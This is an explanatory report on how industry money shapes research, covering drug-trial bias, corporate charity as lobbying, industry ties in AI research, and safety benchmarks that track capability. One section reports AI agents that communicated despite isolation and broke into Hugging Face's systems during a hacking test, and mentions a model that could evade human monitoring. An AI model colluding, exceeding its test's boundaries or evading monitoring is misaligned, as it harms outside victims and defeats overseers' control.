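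Bias can also enter after a trial ends. Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and patients, and that most of the sponsorship effect came from which trials companies published. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to appear in journals, so a reader could overrate the drug even after finding no fault in any published trial. By a rough estimate, including the unpublished trials would shrink the effect by between half and nine tenths, depending on how many there were.

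The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to reject trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see which trials never reported results. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so Oostrom could not attribute the whole decline to registration.

Bias can also enter through the wording of a study's conclusions. A company can truthfully report that its drug did no better than a rival overall, then focus its conclusion on one group of patients who did well. The last ratio in the table is consistent with this, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

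### Biased results and biased agendas

Sponsorship can also change which questions researchers ask. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies on this subject:

- Nineteen showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for example, typically pay for studies of single nutrients and not of whole diets, because they can then market a product that contains the nutrient.
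- Seven used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. These described strategies for reshaping whole fields, including research agendas designed to support the industry's policies and protect it from lawsuits.
- Ten explored researchers' own experience. Industry money tended to move them towards applied work with commercial uses, and their opinions of industry's role tended to match whether they accepted its money.

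The internal documents are the best evidence of intent. The results of the first group of studies could simply reflect that companies naturally research their own products.

In other work, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the food-industry projects they examined concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had disclosed enough detail for analysis, so the figures may not describe the rest of the industry.

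Bias in a research agenda is harder to demonstrate than bias in a result. Researchers can detect biased results by comparing different answers to the same question, but to show that an agenda is biased, someone has to decide which questions deserved funding, and reasonable people disagree about that. Fabbri's review could therefore describe the problem but not measure it with a single ratio. Registering trials can expose missing results, but it doesn't help with questions that were never funded.

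### Charity as a political tool

Corporate giving can also influence the people who write laws. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied 324 foundations of large US companies between 1998 and 2014. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation. Baca was a congressman on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over fees.

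One gift proves little, because Walmart may simply have liked the charity. The economists looked at what happened when committee seats changed. For each company and member of the House of Representatives, they counted the issues that were both lobbied on by the company and handled by the member's committees. They then compared each foundation's gifts to charities in the member's district with its usual giving there, and removed changes shared by all foundations giving to that district at the time.

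A company's gifts to a district rose when the district's member of Congress became more relevant to the company. When a member left Congress, gifts to the district fell and later recovered, which fits with new members starting with less seniority. Donations to candidates from the companies' political action committees followed the same pattern. A general fondness for certain places or causes would not explain these changes.

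The economists estimated how much of the charity was political by assuming that all donations to candidates were. When a member's relevance rose by 10%, those donations rose by about 6.4%, but charitable gifts rose by only 0.4%. If all the charity had been political, it should have risen just as steeply. The ratio of the two increases (0.040% to 0.637% for each 1% rise in relevance) suggests that 6.3% of it was political. The estimate also assumes that a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of gift equally. If a seat raised the value of campaign donations twice as much, the estimate would double to 12.6%.

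Even by the higher figure, most corporate charity has no detectable political purpose. But US companies gave about $18 billion in 2014, and 6.3% of that is $1.13 billion, 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates in a year. The study did not measure what the companies received in return.

A second study by the same group, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), came closer to measuring how corporate giving affects policy. US agencies have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them, and a nonprofit's comment can seem more neutral than a company's. The study matched corporate grants to comments submitted between 2003 and 2016. After a company gave money to a nonprofit, the two were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule the following year.

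The study compared the same company and nonprofit at different times, so a lasting shared interest cannot explain the increase. Their comments were also most alike just after a grant. When a nonprofit that had recently received a grant commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule tended to be more similar to the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues offered two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may wait until a relevant rule comes up and then give to nonprofits that already agree with them. The second is more innocent, and the timing of the grants alone cannot rule it out. But such grants can still mislead an agency that does not know about them, because the agency will count the company's view twice.

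### Oil companies that give more and spill more

Companies may also give to protect their reputation in case something goes wrong. Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018), in *Winning us with trifles*, compared this to insurance and tested the idea on US oil companies. Donations offered some protection, but companies that gave more also had more oil spills afterwards.

Insurers call this problem adverse selection, in which the people most likely to make a claim are also the most eager to buy insurance. In Luo and colleagues' model, dirty companies can have more reason than clean ones to buy goodwill. A large gift could then be a warning sign, even though it does good.

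The companies gave before the spills happened, so they were not giving to make amends for them. But the order of events alone does not rule out other explanations. For instance, a company that expanded its drilling might have both more money to give away and more chances to spill oil. The finding is a reason to check a generous company's safety record, but not to assume that the record is bad.

### What carries over to AI

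The evidence on political giving applies most easily to AI developers because it does not depend on what a company sells. AI developers deal with the same Congress and agencies as the companies in those studies. They can reduce the problem by disclosing their gifts, as Anthropic did when it announced its donations to Public First Action. The evidence on shifts in research agendas probably applies too, since Fabbri and colleagues found such shifts in industries as different as medicine and mining.

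The exact ratios from drug trials do not apply to AI safety research. The standard measure of success in antidepressant trials is the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half, usually after eight weeks. AI safety researchers have no equally settled way to measure whether a chatbot harms lonely users, so they are freer to choose a measure that suits a sponsor. Drug companies must also submit trial reports to a regulator before they can sell a drug, whereas most AI safety research faces no such review.

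Another difference is that journals do not usually require registration for research on technology, even for experiments on health and well-being, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out. This is a serious gap because unpublished trials account for much of the bias in Oostrom's study. Bias in AI research could be larger or smaller than in drug research, but it would be harder to detect.

Some AI research is easier to check than drug research. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so few people can afford to repeat one. If a sponsored paper reports that a safeguard stops a certain attack on a freely available model, a competent critic may be able to test the claim in days.

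The comparison with tobacco depends on whether the company can fix the harm. A tobacco company could not make cigarettes safe, so proof that smoking kills threatened its whole business. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say asbestos and fossil fuel companies also had no "profit-preserving remedy" and chose to keep quiet. Proof that a drug is harmful threatens a drug company less, because it can withdraw that drug and sell others.

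An AI developer may have even more reason to fund research that finds faults in its products. If it learns that its model gives dangerous medical advice, it may be able to retrain the model and sell a better product. Its position is closer to a tobacco company's if the harm comes from something that earns it money, such as a companion chatbot that keeps people talking for hours. For much more capable systems, researchers might find a technical remedy, or they might conclude that the only safe course is to build the systems more slowly. A developer has far less to gain from funding studies that could reach that conclusion.

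## Studies of industry money in technology and AI research

Studies of industry's influence on AI research can seem to disagree because they count different things. Some count papers by company employees, others company-funded papers, and others researchers who have ever worked for a company or taken its money. An employee may need the employer's approval to publish, while a professor who interned at Google ten years ago may have no remaining obligation to the company.

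### How common ties to industry are

Estimates of industry involvement in natural language processing (NLP) research depend heavily on how it is defined. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of papers had at least one company employee as an author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that only 11% of papers at two leading NLP conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. The two studies cover different periods and also use different measures. A paper by company staff may acknowledge no funder because the company pays their salaries.

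In the best-known early study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto for past ties to large technology companies. They found 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015 and could classify 33 of them from the available information. Of those 33, 19 (58%) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. The number rises to 32 (97%) if past jobs, internships and support during a PhD also count.

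The 97% figure is easy to misread because a single internship is enough for a professor to be counted. It also leaves out the 16 professors whose ties were unknown. If none of them had any, the share would be 65%. Among all the professors who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58%) had received industry grants or awards, the same share as among the ethicists. These data give no sign that companies singled out ethicists.

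The Abdallas did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. They said they could not prove any intention to influence research, but argued that the incentives would distort it anyway. Google replied, in *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*, that it had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that its programmes gave unrestricted funding. Yet Google had earlier used the Abdallas' reasoning when it dismissed a campaign group's criticism because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group.

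*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition. It examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted only ties from the previous three to five years, the period covered by the journals' disclosure rules. Company employees co-wrote 8% of the papers. Nearly half (49%) had at least one author with a recent tie, but only 20% mentioned any tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

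This does not mean that companies paid for half the research. The most common tie was earlier work with company employees, and a tie to Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook. But the search probably missed many ties. The team checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Only 21% of the authors had ties to companies, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. About a third of the academics who edited the papers also had ties, and none of the published papers disclosed them. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but companies may simply seek out researchers who are already prominent.

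Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. That estimate is less certain than the others because most reviewers were anonymous, and the team had to extrapolate from 82 who had agreed to be named. The team also disclosed that two of its members belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

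### Company-funded papers get more attention

Company-funded papers are cited more often than others. Gnewuch and Ruas studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers that named no funder.

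The study's summary gives more striking figures, describing 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are misleading because they were calculated by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, and it does not grow in proportion to the size of the group. If every paper had exactly 50 citations, a group of 50 papers and a group of 500 would both have an h-index of 50, but that would be 100% of the papers in the first group and only 10% in the second. The company-funded group was by far the smallest, so this calculation favoured it.

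Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, which, when squared, means that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation (the study's figure of 13.3% is a mistake). The claim that company-funded research is insular is weak too. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but the other two groups favoured their own group even more strongly.

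In social media research, papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as others, including in news reports and policy documents. This may be because companies fund better-known researchers, or give them data and computing power that others lack. Some company-funded papers also introduce tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, that thousands of later papers have to cite. High citation counts are therefore not evidence of bias, but any bias in widely cited company-funded work would reach more readers.

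### Which problems companies study

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers in their sample into five subjects to look for bias in researchers' choice of problems. If industry ties were unrelated to subject, about half the papers in each would have had one. Ties were more common than that in research on how users share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms themselves work. They were about as common as expected in research on mental health, even though companies have much to fear from such research.

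Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. They sorted papers by the authors' employer, so a university paper that OpenAI had paid for would count as academic.

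The companies' safety work mostly covered models before release, especially alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing. Company work on bias had dwindled. Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight risky uses and problems. The table shows four of the eight, with each paper divided among institutions by their share of its authors.

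| Subject | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All eight subjects | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, but the overall difference from universities is small. The differences are larger on some subjects. Companies were twice as likely as universities to write about errors, which make a product less useful to customers, but only a third as likely to write about misinformation, where other people suffer much of the harm. This is what one would expect if companies study the problems that cost them money.

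The row on persuasion, flattery and addiction does not fit this explanation, because universities neglected those subjects just as much. The numbers are small, and the search could easily have missed relevant papers, since its terms included "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "dependence" or "loneliness".

Academic researchers lack companies' records of how people use chatbots, and they face other obstacles too. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, for *Studying People to Study AI*. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people were valuable, but said they lacked the time, money and participants to do them. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less. Gaps in research can therefore exist even when no company wanted them.

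Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to predict which gaps would last. They found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Four subjects accounted for 69 of them:

- 31 were about better ways to train models on human judgments.
- 19 were about interpretability.
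- 10 were about making models reliable in unusual situations or under attack.
- 9 were about testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

For each subject, Delaney and colleagues asked whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human judgments does well on all three counts, since it makes chatbots both less offensive and more helpful. They expected companies to go on neglecting three other subjects:

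- **Model organisms of misalignment.** Researchers deliberately build a model with a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study it. The results could alarm the public, encourage regulation and help a court find that the company knew of a danger.
- **Multi-agent safety.** This concerns harm from several AI systems interacting. When such harm occurs, it may be unclear which company to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.
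- **Safety by design.** This means looking for new kinds of AI that are safe from the start, perhaps with mathematical proof. It could take many years and would not improve current products.

They expected more work on honesty, on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on models' tendency to seek power, and on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it had harmful aims.

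The count ended in July 2024, so it cannot establish whether the three subjects are still neglected in 2026. Strauss and colleagues' data run eight months longer, but their categories are too broad to separate out these subjects. Companies had also not neglected the subjects entirely. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety, but its terms missed relevant work by Google DeepMind. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms despite the incentives against it, which suggests that a company's values can matter (Delaney and colleagues deliberately left values out of their analysis). Subjects that companies neglect may also have other support. For example, a British government agency had committed £59 million to one form of safety by design.

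### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Even when a company works on a safety problem, its reported progress may be only a side effect of building a better product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for this. Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The test asks whether models that are more capable in general also score higher on a given safety benchmark. It has three steps:

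1. Give many models a range of ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combine the results into one capability score for each model. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests and a standard statistical method that finds the combination on which models differ most. For chat models, this one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
2. Give the same models the safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.
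3. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose that five models take two safety benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on resistance to misuse:

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on truthfulness | Rank on resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
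| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For five models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/120, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks. For truthfulness, only B and C change places, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For resisting misuse, *S* is 26 and the correlation is −30%. A developer could expect to improve its truthfulness score just by training a more capable model, but this would not help the model resist misuse.

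Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
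| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to produce harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
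| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

If a quality such as truthfulness correlates highly with capability, problems with it will probably shrink as companies build more capable models, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. The quality still matters, since a truthful model may well be safer than an untruthful one, but money given for safety would achieve more elsewhere. A strongly negative correlation suggests that problems will grow unless someone works on them.

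A low correlation means only that the benchmark measures something other than capability, which may not be safety. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

They also give an example of how a company can mislead with such scores. A benchmark called BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, which a biased model will answer by guessing from stereotypes. For comparison, it includes unambiguous questions that mostly test reading comprehension, and scores on these have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety, though this may not have been deliberate. Academics can also describe ordinary research as safety work to win grants, whoever the funder is.

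Later studies have found weaker links between safety and capability, partly because they tested what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models would choose to use dangerous abilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10%) between safety and general quality. It measured quality with a ranking based on users' votes between chatbots' answers. This ranking is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because Ren and colleagues had classed it as an alignment benchmark and found that its correlation with capability was 62.1%.

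*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were interchangeable. Three of them ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could look safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it chose to report. Two of the benchmarks had seemed to conflict when only seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Patterns in small samples can disappear as more models are added, so Ren and colleagues' results from 26 models also call for some caution.

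One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, had a more basic flaw. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent. Checking whether a benchmark's scores track capability would not reveal this kind of flaw.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the conclusions of safety papers that AI developers funded with those of safety papers they did not fund, so the studies provide no equivalent of the ratios that medical researchers have calculated for drugs and sugary drinks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that even for social media, researchers have not yet examined in detail how industry ties relate to findings on the same topic.

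Researchers could apply Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues' method to a question that many AI papers address, such as whether a particular safeguard withstands attack or whether chatbots make lonely users lonelier. They would need to separate papers by company staff, papers with company grants, papers by authors with past company ties, and papers with no known tie.

Researchers who relied on disclosure statements would underestimate the bias associated with company ties, because they would count papers with undisclosed ties as independent. Suppose that 100 papers have company ties and 60 of them favour the companies, while 100 are independent and 40 of them do. The true difference is 20 percentage points. Now suppose that only 40 of the papers with ties disclose them, roughly the rate in the social media study, and that 24 of those 40 favour the companies. The other 60 would be added to the independent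 group, which would then have 160 papers, of which 76 (47.5%) favour the companies. The difference would appear to be only 12.5 points. Researchers would therefore also have to search CVs and lists of grants.

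## Near-term and speculative risks: what the distinction means and whom it serves

Critics who think developers fund the wrong safety problems often sort the problems into near-term and speculative ones. Some accuse companies of favouring speculative risks, and others accuse them of favouring near-term ones. They disagree partly because the terms mix up how soon a harm would come with how much evidence there is for it.

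### Two scales, four risks

A risk is "near-term" if the harm could happen soon, and "speculative" if people expect the harm mainly from reasoning about more capable systems and have little or no record of it. A risk can therefore be both. For example, someone could use AI to plan a biological attack next year, although no such attack is on record.

| Risk | How soon | How much evidence |
|---|---|---|
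| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Now | Individual cases and lawsuits, but no agreement on how common the harm is or how often the chatbot causes it |
| AI-aided hacking | Now | Strong, including reports of real attacks |
| AI-aided biological attack | Possibly within a few years | No known attack, but growing evidence that models have relevant abilities |
| Loss of human control over AI | Disputed | No catastrophe, but some smaller incidents since July 2026 |

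The evidence on hacking includes an attack that Anthropic believed was the first large one carried out with little human help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, cites that attack as a warning about biology, because models' measured abilities in the two fields have grown together. It has found that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, each in their own speciality. Scientific American reports that scientists have already used AI to design and make a virus not found in nature. These findings show what models can do, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the biological risk belongs somewhere in the middle of the evidence scale.

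Neither scale measures how bad a harm would be, though people often assume that near-term harms are modest and speculative ones enormous. A biological attack could happen soon and do enormous harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) further blurs the distinction between near-term and speculative risks by arguing that the harm AI already does to society could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weakened trust in health officials, a later pandemic might kill more people.

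The label "near-term" can also be useful to a donor. The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme covers the same four risks as the table, and its head, Wojciech Zaremba, calls them all "large, near-term risks" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. They include both harm to today's teenagers and models that may one day surpass human intelligence. Zaremba may sincerely expect such models soon, but readers cannot tell from the label which kind of problem gets the money. Similarly, calling a danger "speculative" lets someone dismiss it without discussing how likely it is.

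### The charge of distraction

Many critics say that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies. An article in the online magazine Flux suggested that the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about existential risk (human extinction or something similarly final) partly because pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harm AI does now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, both critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in 2023. That year, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

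The full charge is that a company has three reasons to focus on speculative risks rather than near-term ones. A warning that its product could end the world implies that the product is very powerful. Nobody can sue over a harm that has not happened. And officials who are busy with distant risks have less time for people who are already suffering.

These critics wrote mainly about what companies say. Applying their criticism to safety funding requires also looking at what companies fund, because a company can talk about extinction and spend its money on something else.

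*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests each premise of the charge. One premise is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, which then drew attention from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. It concedes that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead. But it also notes that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. A company trying to hide those harms behind a distant catastrophe would presumably talk about them less.

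*Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial differently, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason for someone to study the risk, but it doesn't show that a company funded such a study for that reason.

### The charge of neglect

Other critics say developers fund small, popular projects on present problems while leaving the gravest dangers of their race to superhuman AI unaddressed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt that race, consider the companies' safety plans hopelessly inadequate. They criticize the race rather than the companies' philanthropy, but their criticism is easy to extend to the philanthropy, because a grant costs a company little and a company that slowed down could lose its lead.

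A milder version of the charge concerns access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would keep neglecting new, safer kinds of AI also fits this charge.

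Some evidence suggests that the public worries more about near-term problems than speculative ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and concluded that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. A company that wanted goodwill would therefore probably gain more from a grant for teenagers' safety than from one for research on superhuman AI. The finding also weakens the charge that speculative risks distract the public from near-term ones, because a subject that most people find remote is unlikely to distract them.

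Zaremba's essay contains a reply to the charge of neglect. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought AI's benefits depended primarily on solving alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through many measures, such as insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and building codes. On this view, a small project can be one useful measure among many. The comparison also shows a limit of philanthropy, since grants cannot forbid dangerous practices the way building codes can.

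### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The best direct test of the charge of distraction is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

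The experiments compared four groups. One read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, one read about its immediate harms, one read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

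The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the warnings also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values that Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
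|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven measures rose, though only one of the increases was statistically significant. The seventh, perceived impact, fell by 0.42, which just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This drop deserves attention because correcting for multiple tests can hide real effects as well as chance ones. But it did not appear again in the larger third study. That study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely.

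Participants in every group also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, in terms of both AI's capability and the likelihood of harm. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make ordinary people care less about present harms, but the conclusion is too strong because they did not test whether years of such coverage would, or whether legislators, journalists and grant-makers respond in the same way.

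Above all, the experiments did not test where money goes. People can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a foundation with $10 million that spends $8 million on one has only $2 million left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. An institution could neglect those harms even if the public still worried about them.

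### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their models had compromised other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

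Researchers had long worried that AI agents might escape their limits and work together against people's wishes, but they had argued mostly from theory and laboratory demonstrations. After July, they could also cite a break-in with a real victim. This strengthened the evidence for the risk, but only partly. The agents were already taking part in a hacking test, so the break-in is evidence that they would ignore the test's boundaries, but much weaker evidence that they would attack someone unprompted. It also fell far short of people permanently losing control of AI.

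The incident partly weakens the charge of distraction, because it showed that loss of control can carry legal risk for developers. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A company that now funds research on runaway agents may produce evidence that its opponents can use in court. Attention to this risk can still flatter a company, however, because news that its agents broke into another firm also advertises their skill.

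The charge of neglect is stronger here because the danger arose in a developer's own testing, where grants to outsiders have little effect. In September, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, starting in the United States. The help consists of AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had launched Astra, its most advanced model, which could sometimes evade human monitoring. Better-defended services would be harder for a stray agent to break into, but the pledge does not make OpenAI's agents any safer.

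OpenAI can answer that the proper remedy is internal and would not appear in any list of grants. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes confining models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and monitoring them closely once staff start using them. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research already concentrates on models before release. Grants are therefore a poor guide to a developer's overall work on loss of control, but they do show what it chooses to support outside the company.

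### Where the grants have gone

The table sorts published commitments by kind of risk for the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme and for two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Risk | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable users | Sum not published | $2 million | None among the gifts considered here |
| AI-aided hacking | Sum not published | $1 billion in tools, training and aid | $4 million, plus up to $100 million in credits |
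| AI-aided biological attack | $17.2 million to SecureBio | Part of up to £200 million in credits and model access | Part of the same £200 million |
| Loss of control | Sum not published | $7.5 million | Part of the Alignment Project, sum not published |

Zaremba says the AI Resilience grants that the foundation was finalising total more than $130 million, but doesn't divide that sum among the four risks. The SecureBio grant, if included, is about 13% of the total. It pays for a system that reads all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swab samples, so it can detect even previously unknown viruses. SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three.

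The £200 million is for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes up to £300 million in total government funding and company commitments. The government is providing £100 million, and the companies are contributing credits and model access instead of cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model through a programme described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (OpenAI).

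The table leaves out joint gifts that cannot be divided by donor, such as the $12.5 million for open-source security. It also leaves out work that fits none of the four risks, including the 14 policy projects listed in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which mainly concern economic opportunity and society's resilience.

The largest commitment by far is for hacking, the best documented of the four, although speculative risks should get the most money if the charge of distraction is right. Older grants give the charge some support. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a grants database entry, records that OpenAI's nonprofit gave to the Center for AI Safety in 2024 and 2025. The center published the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which leading scientists and chief executives signed. However, the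 grants were for research, and the record does not show that they took money from work on present harms.

A narrower version of the charge is more convincing. OpenAI's $2 million pledge for research on children is the smallest sum in the table, less than a third of what OpenAI gave for alignment and 0.2% of its pledge for cyberdefence. Yet in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, put children first in a list of areas where concerns about AI were "already apparent".

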